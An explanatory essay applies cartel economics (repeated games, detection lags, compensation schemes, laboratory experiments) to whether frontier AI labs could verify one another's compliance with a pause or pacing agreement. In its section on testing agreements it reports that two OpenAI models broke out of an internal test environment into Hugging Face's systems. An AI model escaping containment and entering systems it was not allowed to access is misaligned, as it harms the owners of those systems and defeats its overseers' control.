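# How Illegal Cartels Monitor Compliance Without Courts, and the Lessons for AI Labs

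## What a cartel must do for itself, and what AI labs want to agree on

A cartel is a group of competing firms or states that agree to limit output, fix prices or divide customers. The oil-exporting governments of OPEC form one, and so did the vitamin makers that fixed world prices in the 1990s. Most countries forbid firms to make such agreements, so a member that catches another cheating cannot sue. The cartels that lasted developed their own ways to identify and punish cheaters. In 2026, several companies that build the most capable AI models began to discuss slowing down together or following common safety standards. Courts may also be unwilling to enforce an agreement like that, and the companies so far have only rough ways to check on one another.

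### Why members cheat

Suppose two firms, A and B, are the only makers of some chemical. A tonne costs $30 to make. The price starts at $150 a tonne and drops by a dollar for every thousand tonnes they sell in total each year. If they compete, each sells 40,000 tonnes a year at $70 a tonne and earns $1.6 million. Now suppose they agree on a quota, meaning the amount (or the share of total sales) that a member may produce or sell. If the quota is 30,000 tonnes each, the price rises to $90 and each firm earns $1.8 million.

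Yearly profits, in millions of dollars, then depend on who keeps to the quota:

| | B sells 30,000 tonnes | B sells 40,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells 30,000 tonnes** | A 1.8, B 1.8 | A 1.5, B 2.0 |
| **A sells 40,000 tonnes** | A 2.0, B 1.5 | A 1.6, B 1.6 |

If A oversells by 10,000 tonnes while B keeps its word, the price falls from $90 to $80. A makes $50 on each extra tonne, or $500,000 in total, but loses $10 on each of the 30,000 tonnes it was already selling, or $300,000. That leaves A $200,000 better off and B $300,000 worse off. The cheat bears only part of the loss from the price drop it causes, and with ten equal members instead of two, it would bear about a tenth.

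If A suspects that B is already overselling, A should oversell too, since 1.6 is more than 1.5. So each firm does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but if both break it, both do worse than if they had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Defection means secretly breaking the agreement for one's own gain. The table covers a single year, but whether defecting is worthwhile for A also depends on how long it stays secret. The $200,000 would be worth having if B took three years to find out, but it might not be if B found out within a week and could punish A.

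### The jobs a court would otherwise do

A firm can sue a supplier that breaks an ordinary contract. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains why a cartel member can't enforce its agreement in court, at least in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the federal ban on agreements in restraint of trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors case by case, weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing the justification. Lawyers call these illegal per se, and an agreement to limit output is the standard example. Courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, and a member that sued anyway would have to produce it, giving their best evidence to prosecutors and to customers, who can claim triple damages. OPEC's members stay out of court for a different reason, which is that no court has the power to order a government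 to pump less oil.

Illegality also makes ordinary business tools dangerous. Members hesitate to write down their terms or openly hire an accountant, because any record detailed enough to show that one member cheated would also be enough to convict the others.

That leaves the members with four tasks: set terms, observe conduct, respond to breaches and deal with outsiders. Setting terms is harder than it sounds, because members must agree on details such as which year's sales the quotas start from and what happens to the quotas when demand drops. If the terms are vague, nobody can be sure that a member broke them.

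Observing conduct is harder. The sales figures come from the firms with the most reason to misreport them, and a low market price can have more than one cause. When B sees the price at $80, it cannot tell whether A oversold or customers just bought less that year. The detection lag is the time between a defection and its discovery by the other members, and the cheating firm keeps profiting during that time.

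Punishing a cheater also costs the punisher money. In the example, B can respond only by overselling in turn, which cuts A's profit from $2.0 million to $1.6 million and leaves both firms with less than they earned under the quota. A price of $90 for something that costs $30 to make also gives firms outside the agreement a reason to enter the market.

### The labs' version of the problem

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem, but their purpose is very different. The chemical cartel exists to raise its members' profits, and its customers pay $20 more per tonne and buy 20,000 fewer tonnes. A safety agreement between labs is meant to reduce harm to third parties, who may never have bought anything from a lab. It might still hurt paying customers. Four subscribers sued in September 2026 after lab leaders publicly backed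 a slowdown, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An agreement's purpose matters a great deal to whether anyone should want it to hold, but it doesn't affect whether one lab can tell that another has broken it.

The most explicit offer came from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. They wrote that this might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. They also wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed that let developers verify that others around the world had really slowed or stopped, and if the other developers at or near the frontier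 verifiably did the same.

Favaro and Clark's conditions for a pause are much the same as a cartel's tasks. Several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms, and someone would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each lab would also have to be able to check the others. Favaro and Clark thought this much harder than in past arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many innocent uses. They acknowledged the temptation to keep going, since "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." The only penalty the statement implies is that Anthropic would start up again.

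It was an expectation, not a promise, and it required nothing of Anthropic until somebody built the verification. In November, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted the industry to slow down. That fits awkwardly with the June text, which seemed more open to pausing.

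Anthropic saw little benefit in pausing alone. Favaro and Clark wrote that a single lab could do so immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the labs' position in the same terms as the table above: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab that slows alone risks losing.

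The comparison fits well, but the payoffs differ in important ways. A chemical maker that oversells gains a year's extra profit, whereas a lab that keeps training while its rivals stop might gain a permanent lead. Labs would also share the gains from restraint with the rest of the world, while cartel members keep them all, so labs have less private reason to comply. Felstead adds that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it had better keep going, a motive no chemical maker has. On the other hand, a lab's leaders may fear the outcome of an unchecked race, which would make winning it by cheating worth less to them. Nobody knows how these incentives balance out in any particular company.

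### The July statement

Seven weeks after Anthropic's essay, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and they asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

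The statement had 1,134 signatures on launch day, 28 July (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement's wording.

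Support for the letter was uneven across labs. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced a launch-day tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's lab and now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Such an absence would also concern a cartel organiser, because a large producer outside the agreement can undo it.

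The people who signed the statement wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes their published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The statement is therefore decent evidence that many insiders see the dilemma, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular set of terms.

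### Four things labs might agree on

"Slowing down" and "safety standards" cover several different promises. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) separated common safety standards from limits on the rate of progress. It helps to split each of those again, because a rival would have to observe something different in each case.

A pacing agreement, which limits how fast labs advance AI capabilities, is the closest thing to a cartel's quota, but it is also the hardest to put a number on. One candidate measure is the length of software task that a model can complete on its own, which the independent evaluator METR tracks. Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. Labs could in principle promise to hold the doubling time at eight months. But they would first have to agree that this measure reflects what worries them, and METR had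 already found one Claude model near the upper end of what its tests could measure.

Agreements on pacing also carry the greatest antitrust risk. Felstead argues that a formal agreement to pause risks being treated as per se illegal because it plainly limits output. The features that would make it work, such as verification and consequences for defection, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Labs would then be in the same position as the chemical makers, because every record that helped them maintain the agreement would also be a legal liability.

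Labs might instead limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This would be more like a tonnage quota. The bluntest version is a temporary ban on large training runs, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposed in 2023 in an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused, in Felstead's view because none could be confident that the others would follow. Unlike a tonnage quota, a compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve, because labs can get a more capable model out of the same number of operations.

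A testing agreement would require less of labs. They would promise to test a model, or let outsiders test it, before selling it. Releases are public, so rivals could at least see when a test was due. In July Clark claimed that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A testing agreement can also require pauses after failed tests, which makes it a conditional pacing agreement. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other labs. Those labs then pause similar models until someone has investigated and fixed the danger.

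A rule about releases also doesn't cover models that a lab never releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported OpenAI as saying that one of the two was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A duty to test before release would not have applied to that model.

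An agreement among AI labs would cover internal safety practices, including how a lab guards its models against theft, how it monitors them while they work, and when it halts development. Many labs have already put such rules in a safety framework, a published policy stating which safeguards the lab will apply at which levels of model capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord lab leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 also covers such practices, with internal controls and outside auditors.

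It is very hard for outsiders to see whether a lab is following the practices it has promised. OpenAI's policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, according to Nolan. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did, and its rivals had no way to find out.

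## Theory: when a promise no court enforces can hold

If A and B sold their chemical only once, both would cheat. But they sell it every year, and each can respond this year to what the other did last year. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. In such a game, a promise can hold without a court if cheating now leads to a large enough loss later.

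### How patient the members must be

Firms interact over periods of equal length, such as months. Profits are measured relative to what a firm earns in a period when the agreement has collapsed and everyone competes, so that profit counts as 0. Each firm earns c when everyone complies. A firm that defects while the rest comply earns d, which is larger than c. For A and B, the period is a year, c is $200,000 and d is $400,000.

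The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period's gains relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar two periods away is worth 81 cents. If a firm cooperates forever and gains c each period, those gains are worth c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ) today.

Now suppose a firm defects and the others find out after k periods. They respond with reversion, which means ending cooperation for a time or, in this simplest case, for good. The defector earns d in each of the k periods and 0 ever after, which is worth d(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) today. Cooperating pays at least as well if c ≥ d(1 − δ^k), which rearranges to:

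δ^k ≥ 1 − c/d

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the same condition in different notation. They add that large, infrequent orders have much the same effect as a detection lag, because firms must wait longer for the next chance to punish.

If defecting yields four times as much as cooperating (d = 4c), the right-hand side is 0.75. δ must then be at least 0.75 if detection takes one period, about 0.93 if it takes four, and about 0.98 if it takes twelve. A and B have less to gain from cheating, so their δ need only be 0.5 if detection takes a year and about 0.79 if it takes three.

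δ^k is today's value of a dollar that arrives when the cheating is discovered. With d = 4c, the agreement can hold only if that dollar is worth at least 75 cents today. At an interest rate of 10% a year, it stays above 75 cents for about three years, and most cartels could surely catch a cheat in that time. If interest were the only reason to discount the future, secret agreements would be fairly easy to keep, even though these thresholds look strict.

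But members may also doubt that the arrangement will last. Suppose the game has a probability h of ending each period, perhaps because prosecutors raid the firms or a new product makes theirs worthless. Next period's profit then arrives only with probability 1 − h, so δ(1 − h) replaces δ in every formula. With d = 4c, δ = 0.95 and h = 0, the agreement can hold with a lag of up to five periods. If h is 10%, the effective discount factor is 0.855, and the agreement can hold with a lag of at most one period.

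### When detection is a matter of chance

A cheat rarely knows when its rivals will find out. Suppose they catch an ongoing defection with probability p in each period. The defector earns d now, and with probability 1 − p it gets away with it and faces the same prospect next period. The value of cheating, W, is therefore d + δ(1 − p)W, which works out to d/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Cooperation holds if c/(1 − δ) is at least that large, or:

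p ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c)/(δc)

With d = 4c, members with a discount factor δ of 0.99 need only a 3% chance per period of catching a cheat. At δ = 0.9 they need 33%. Below 0.75 the formula gives a probability greater than 1, so no amount of monitoring would be enough. The chance of the game ending, h, also raises the requirement. At δ = 0.95 the members need a 16% chance of detection, but if h is 10% they need 51%.

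Patience and detection can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a much more general version of this result. They measure a deviation's detectability by how much it changes the probabilities of the signals that anyone might observe. If detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ, every equilibrium stays close to what the players would do in a one-off game.

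Their result holds even if a neutral mediator sees all the signals and advises each player in private. So if members' existing data hardly change when somebody cheats, an intermediary (an outside firm or association that collects, checks or circulates members' data) can't save the agreement just by pooling them. It would have to gather new evidence.

### Stigler and the secret price cut

The formulas take p as given. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, had already asked what determines it. He argued that enforcing a cartel basically consists of detecting secret price cuts, because rivals will match any cut they know about, which makes the cut unprofitable.

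Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival hears about any one discount. If a firm gives the discount to 100 customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 customers it is almost certain. A cheat will therefore offer secret discounts to a few large buyers and charge small ones the agreed price. Stigler also predicted that cartels would do especially well when selling to governments, which open sealed bids in public and so expose any member that bids low, and badly in construction, where the major buyers keep changing.

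When members can't see prices, they can still watch customers. A discount helps a cheat only if it wins business, so in Stigler's model each firm looks for regular buyers who leave. It suspects a rival if it loses unusually many regulars and that rival picks up an unusually large share of them, with each figure more than one standard deviation above its average. Stigler calculated how much a cheat could raise its sales without arousing suspicion. With two sellers, 20 buyers and a 95% chance that a buyer stays with its usual supplier, the gain was 6.9%. With 400 buyers it was only 1.5%, because random movements largely cancel out in a big group. With 20 buyers who stayed only 80% of the time, it was 12.6%.

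That rule would also produce a lot of false accusations. Stigler put the probability of the suspicious pattern arising by chance at about 10%, so a firm that checked every month would wrongly suspect an honest rival about once a year. A stricter rule would need more data. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to gambling with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 in 1,000 is almost certainly being cheated. The cheating continues, however, while the player waits for those extra rounds. Part of the detection lag is therefore the time needed to gather enough evidence, and faster reporting won't remove it.

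Stigler thought the best remedy was to fix market shares, inspect each member's output and redistribute the gains from any departure from quota. A firm that can't keep the gains from extra sales has no reason to cut its price. But antitrust authorities could easily find the payments and output records. A cartel with weak enforcement could instead keep its price only slightly above the competitive level, so that members would gain little by cheating.

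### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Members still have to decide what to do when the evidence is ambiguous. Green and Porter studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), where firms choose their own output and can't see one another's. They all see the market price, which depends on total output and on random swings in demand. Economists call this public monitoring, because all members see the same signal of conduct. Under private monitoring, each member sees only its own data.

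The firms agree on a trigger price. For A and B, where the quota price is $90 and overselling by one firm lowers it to $80, the trigger might be $85. If the price falls below the trigger, both firms return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume their quotas. Selling an extra tonne earns a firm more now but makes this price war more likely. The firms set the terms so that the added risk just offsets the gain.

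With the terms set this way, nobody cheats, so every price war is caused by weak demand, and the members know it. They must still carry out each price war, because if they forgave low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, members could oversell without being punished and would start doing so.

Green and Porter illustrate how much time firms could spend in price wars with a hypothetical industry that sees prices weekly. In normal times the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. On average the firms cooperate for 40 weeks and then fight for ten, so they spend a fifth of their time at competitive prices although no one has broken the agreement. Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s were similar. In this model, price wars help hold the cartel together, though economists had usually read them as signs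 that a cartel was falling apart.

The model applies only when the industry is stable and its firms can neither divide customers by region nor single out one member for punishment. When they cannot single anyone out, noise substantially reduces what they can gain by cooperating. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky 2024) illustrates this with a simple game. Two partners each get 2 per period if both work. If one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other loses 1, and if both shirk they get 0. They see only whether their joint project went well. Suppose it goes well 90% of the time when both work and 60% when one shirks. If the two must always act alike, the most either can average is 2 − 0.1/0.3, or about 1.67, where 0.1 is the chance of a false alarm and 0.3 is the drop in the success rate when one shirks.

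The discount factor doesn't appear in that calculation. Once the partners are patient enough to cooperate at all, more patience doesn't help, because they can punish less often but lose more each time. Better information would help. If the partners had a separate signal of each one's effort, whoever got a bad signal could pay the other a fine. Shirking makes a bad signal 30 percentage points more likely, so a fine of 3.33 would cost a shirker an extra 1 on average, which is enough to cancel the gain from shirking. Honest partners would pay and receive equal amounts over time and average the full 2, because a fine moves profit between members instead of destroying it as a price war does.

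Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out the best way for cartel members to punish when they can only punish everyone at once. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), they reduced the repeated game to a family of one-period games. In each one, a player's payoff is that period's profit plus the value of the future play that follows from the price everyone sees. That future play must itself be an equilibrium, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

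They showed that the best symmetric scheme in Green and Porter's setting can work with only two levels of output and two sets of prices that determine when members switch between them. The price during a price war then helps determine when the war ends, whereas Green and Porter fixed its length in advance. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended the approach to a broader class of games and found what they called a "bang-bang" property. Members can do as well as possible by switching between extreme outcomes, so a cartel doesn't need finely graded punishments.

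### Making honest reports pay

Many cartels have no market price to watch. If each firm negotiates privately with industrial customers, it knows only its own prices and sales. In *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales*, Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz first studied an easier case, where prices are secret but everyone can see sales. They found that punishing all members alike can't sustain any collusion in the games they examined, but that collusion can survive if firms that sell more than their quotas compensate those that sell less.

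In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), Harrington and Skrzypacz modeled a cartel in which sales are secret too, as they were in the lysine and vitamins cartels. Each period, every firm sets a price, learns its own sales and reports a figure to the others, which may be false. Each firm then pays a fixed amount, z, for each unit it reported, and the others split the money equally. Every firm can see the reports and the payments. A random draw then decides whether the cartel continues or collapses for good, and the probability of collapse depends on the total sales reported.

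Suppose three firms make a chemical for $30 a tonne, and competition always keeps the price $10 above cost, at $40. They set z at $20, so a firm pays $20 for each tonne it sells, split equally between the other two. It also gives up the $10 it would have received if a rival had made the sale. Winning the sale therefore costs an extra $30, and each firm prices as if a tonne cost $60 to make. The price rises to $70, and no firm wants to undercut it. When the three sell equal amounts, the payments cancel out, and each keeps a margin of $40 a tonne instead of $10.

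This amounts to charging a firm $30 for each tonne it sells beyond its third of the market and giving the money to the firms that sold less than their third. Real cartels often did this through compensation sales, in which a member that had sold more than its quota bought from one that had sold less. A purchase at a price above cost transfers profit to the seller, and in these markets it looked like ordinary business.

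All of this depends on honest reports, and a firm that leaves a tonne out of its report saves $20. No one can check the figure directly. If total demand were known, the others could add up the reports and see that some sales were missing, but when demand is random, a low total might just mean a bad month. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, the cartel is therefore more likely to collapse the lower the reported total. Each missing tonne raises the chance of collapse slightly, and the members set that increase so that the firm's expected loss of future profit is at least the $20 it saves by under-reporting.

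This gives firms a reason to exaggerate. A firm could report sales it never made and pay $20 for each to raise the total. To deter this, the scheme raises the cartel's risk of collapse whenever the reports add up to more than the largest possible demand, since somebody must then have lied. A firm can never be sure that demand isn't already at its maximum, so any exaggeration might push the total over. For patient firms, that risk outweighs the benefit. Reporting honestly and then refusing to hand over the money would also leave a firm worse off, because everyone sees the refusal and the cartel ends at once.

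As in Green and Porter's model, the deterrent costs members profit even when they all comply. Suppose demand varies evenly between 50,000 and 70,000 tonnes a period, averaging 60,000. Each firm gains $30 a tonne from the cartel on 20,000 tonnes, or $600,000. But demand is on average 10,000 tonnes below its maximum, and the scheme treats that shortfall like missing sales. At $20 a tonne, the shortfall costs each firm $200,000 in expected future profit, leaving it $400,000 better off. If demand ranged from 20,000 to 100,000 tonnes, the average shortfall would be 40,000 tonnes and the deterrent would cost each firm $800,000, more than the $600,000 it gains from the cartel.

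Besides patience, then, the scheme needs demand that is fairly predictable. When the competitive price is cost plus a fixed margin, as here, the requirement is:

μ/(M − μ) > n − 1

where μ is average demand, M is its maximum and n is the number of firms. If demand varies evenly, three firms can cope as long as the maximum is less than three times the minimum. Four firms can cope with a factor of two, and ten with only 1.25. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many cartels meet this condition, because most sell commodities and only unexpected swings in demand count. They also assume that total demand doesn't depend on the price. That is reasonable for an ingredient that makes up a small part of the customer's costs, but not for every product.

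Outside evidence could only partly ease the problem. As Harrington and Skrzypacz note, a firm can prove that it made a sale by producing an invoice, but no document proves that it didn't make one. AI labs would have the same difficulty, since a lab that opens its records of one training run hasn't shown that there was no other.

The threat of collapse has the least historical support of any part of the model. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that members discussed what would end their cartels. Even the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a written contract that fined countries $4 for each excess ton, did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay. They assume that members understood the threat without stating it, which may be right, but the records don't confirm it.

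### What the models leave open

These models show only that an agreement can hold. A standard result, set out in *Repeated Games* (Manea 2016), is that if players are patient enough and can see each other's actions, the threat of permanently returning to competition can support any feasible outcome that leaves everyone better off than competing. That includes strict quotas, lax ones and very unequal ones. Competing every period is also an equilibrium. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that firms have to reach a common understanding of which outcome they are aiming for, which is hard to do without talking. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, conclude that theory can't predict whether a cartel will succeed.

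Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* shows that cartel members can sometimes earn more when they don't see one another's conduct, because detailed data can also help a firm plan a more profitable defection.

The payoffs are assumptions too. Real members have to guess each other's c, d and δ, which can change from year to year. The basic model also assumes that a defector keeps no advantage once the others find out, but an AI lab might keep the lead it gained in secret. If that lead were worth as much per period as cooperation, the threat of going back to competition wouldn't deter the lab, however patient it was. Rivals would have to catch the lab before its lead grew that large.

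Finally, members may not carry out a punishment that also hurts them. After a defection, everyone would do better by forgiving it and starting again, and a firm that expects to be forgiven has little to fear. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games the option to forgive limits how much cooperation players can sustain. Under its stricter test, a set of equilibria is credible only if none of them is better for everybody than another. Permanent reversion fails this test because all the members would rather return to the agreement. Compensation is less vulnerable because the firms that collect it don't want to waive it. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, however, the threat behind the payments is still a collapse that everyone would want to undo. But in the experiment reported in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper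 and Kühn, 2014), players colluded more when they had the chance to renegotiate.

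## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, messages and punishment

Cooper and Kühn ran the same game with and without renegotiation, so they could show that it helped their players. Economists can't do this with real cartels. They mostly see the cartels that prosecutors caught, and they rarely know exactly what each member could observe or what the members said to one another. In a laboratory, they can change what players observe or what they can say to one another, one at a time, and keep everything else fixed.

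The players are usually students, however, and in the main experiments below they typically earned between $15 and $35 for an hour or two. Unlike real firms, they know the rules and everyone's payoffs, and they have no board or shareholders to answer to. So the experiments are better evidence of what helps or hurts cooperation than of how large those effects would be in a company.

### How clearly players see each other

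In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 240 Ohio State undergraduates play a two-player version of Green and Porter's market. In each round, both players chose a low or a high output. If both chose low, they got 25 points each, and if both chose high, they got 16 each. If one chose high and the other low, the high-output player got 28 and the other got 15. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, which stands in for a discount factor of 0.9.

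In most sessions, players couldn't see what their partner had chosen. Instead, they both saw a number that averaged 20 if both had chosen low, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The random error around these averages had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the low-noise sessions, 5.7 in the medium ones and 14 in the high ones. Each defection lowered the number by only 2 points on average, so it was almost impossible to detect under high noise.

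The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the players got, from 0% if they always chose high to 100% if they always chose low.

| What players saw | Most that theory allows | What players achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's exact choice | 100% | 85% |
| Number with low noise | 95% | 77% |
| Number with medium noise | 49% | 70% |
| Number with high noise | 0% | 47% |
| Nothing | 0% | 27% |
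| Exact choice, but a new partner every round | 0% | 42% |

The theory correctly predicts that noise reduces cooperation, but not by how much. Players with clear information fell short of the best possible result, while players with poor information did better than any symmetric equilibrium allows. Monitoring can't explain all of that excess, because players who changed partners every round still captured 42% of the gain from cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that encourage cooperation, and they think this raised scores in every session.

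Players also came closer to the theory's predictions with practice. Scores started out almost the same in every version of the game, but cooperation then rose in the versions where it can last in theory and fell in the others. Cooperation under heavy noise might well have fallen further in a longer experiment.

The players were also more forgiving than the firms in Green and Porter's model. In all but one version, the strategy that best fitted their choices depended only on the latest number. It was to choose low output if the number was above a threshold and high output if it was below, so players went back to cooperating as soon as the number recovered. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring and found that players sustained cooperation under all three. Players were more lenient when their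 information was noisy, which reduced the damage from false alarms.

The evidence on timing is less clear. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an earlier experiment by Cason and Khan in which players contributed to a common fund and learned about one another's contributions either immediately or after a delay. The delay made no significant difference, although slower detection should make cheating more attractive. But the game had a fixed number of rounds, so the threat of future punishment may have been weak anyway.

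In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly normally helps players collude, but it stopped helping when they saw only a noisy price. A firm that can respond immediately may also punish on too little evidence, much like a firm that applies Stigler's rule every month.

Checking the facts later can still help players collude. In an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, also described by Aoyagi and Fréchette, the organisers sometimes falsified the profits that players saw. Players colluded more if they found out afterwards which figures were false than if they never learned. The disclosure worked rather like a late audit, since players could then tell whether their rival was to blame for a bad result.

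### Talking, with two to eight firms

In most theories of collusion, talk helps only by letting firms settle on one of the many possible agreements. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested this with 168 students in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100 and had no production costs. The cheapest firm sold to all 300 customers, and firms that tied split the sales. In the main sessions, students played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each.

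| Number of firms | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once players could talk. Everyone already saw every rival's price after each round, so the chat can't have worked by improving detection. Prices rose even in markets with eight firms, where collusion should have been impossible in theory. A firm that undercut the others took the whole market instead of its share, so collusion among n firms required a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.875 for eight firms, but after the 20th round of each phase the chance of another round, which acts as the discount factor, was only 5/6, or about 0.83.

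Talking helped groups of four firms collude more than it helped groups of two or eight. Two firms already did fairly well through tacit coordination, in which rivals align their conduct by watching and signalling, without explicit agreement. Eight firms struggled even when they could talk. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann 2018) also found that tacit collusion was easier for two firms when players chose quantities instead of prices. If firms set up illegal cartels only when talking is worth the risk, cartels may be less common in the most concentrated industries than economists would expect. The number of leading AI labs is closer to four than to two, which suggests that they would lose a lot if antitrust law kept them from talking. But Fonseca and Normann warn against applying their exact numbers to real markets.

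The benefit of talking also lasted after the talking stopped. In six other four-firm markets, players could chat in the first phase but not in the second. Prices averaged 89 with chat and 67 after it ended, compared with 6 in the four-firm markets where players had never talked. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because groups that stayed silent through both phases averaged less than 6 in the second. After the chat ended, though, average prices varied widely between groups, and prices tended to drift down.

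Players used the chat to repair agreements as well as to make them. Players undercut an agreed price of 100 by charging 99 on 19 occasions, and in eight of those cases the group kept the price from falling further. In a two-firm market, one player who had cheated apologised and offered to charge 100 in the next round while the other firm charged 99, which amounts to a compensation sale.

Forgiving cheaters did not always restore cooperation. One eight-firm group held its price at 100 for 12 rounds until firm A undercut the rest. Firm G threatened a price war, A apologised, and everyone agreed to carry on. A cheated again in the next round, as did B, and C cheated in the round after that. Each time the others talked G out of retaliating. A and H then cheated in the fourth consecutive round with cheating, and G finally set a price of zero, but by then the threat no longer deterred cheating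 and the group never got back to 100. Groups whose firms took turns charging the lowest price did better. Five markets used that scheme repeatedly, and no firm ever broke it.

Players in these markets could not lie about their sales, whereas members in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model can. *Communication And Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) comes closer to that problem by comparing hard information, which others can verify, with soft information, which they can't. Prices rose substantially with soft information but only slightly with hard information. So sharing reliable data may do little for a group that hasn't also discussed its plans.

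### Threats, promises and reproaches

Cooper and Kühn studied which messages matter for collusion. Their 346 students at Case Western Reserve University played a pricing game with two linked periods and a new partner each game. If both players set a high price in the first period, each earned 60 points. A player who undercut with a medium price earned 114, and the partner lost 24. In the second period, each player earned 120 if both chose the high price, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low.

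Colluding in both periods therefore earned a player 180 points. A player who cheated earned only 144 if the other player responded with a low price, so that threat was enough to deter cheating. A medium price was too weak a deterrent because the cheater still earned 204.

All the students played ten games without communicating, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in the first period. Some groups could then send messages from a fixed menu. Collusion jumped but soon collapsed, even when the menu let players say how they would respond to cheating. With that menu, only 12% chose the high price in the last game. Players made threats, but these were usually too mild. With free chat before the first period, collusion fell for several games and then recovered to 72%. It was higher and steadier when players could also chat between the two periods.

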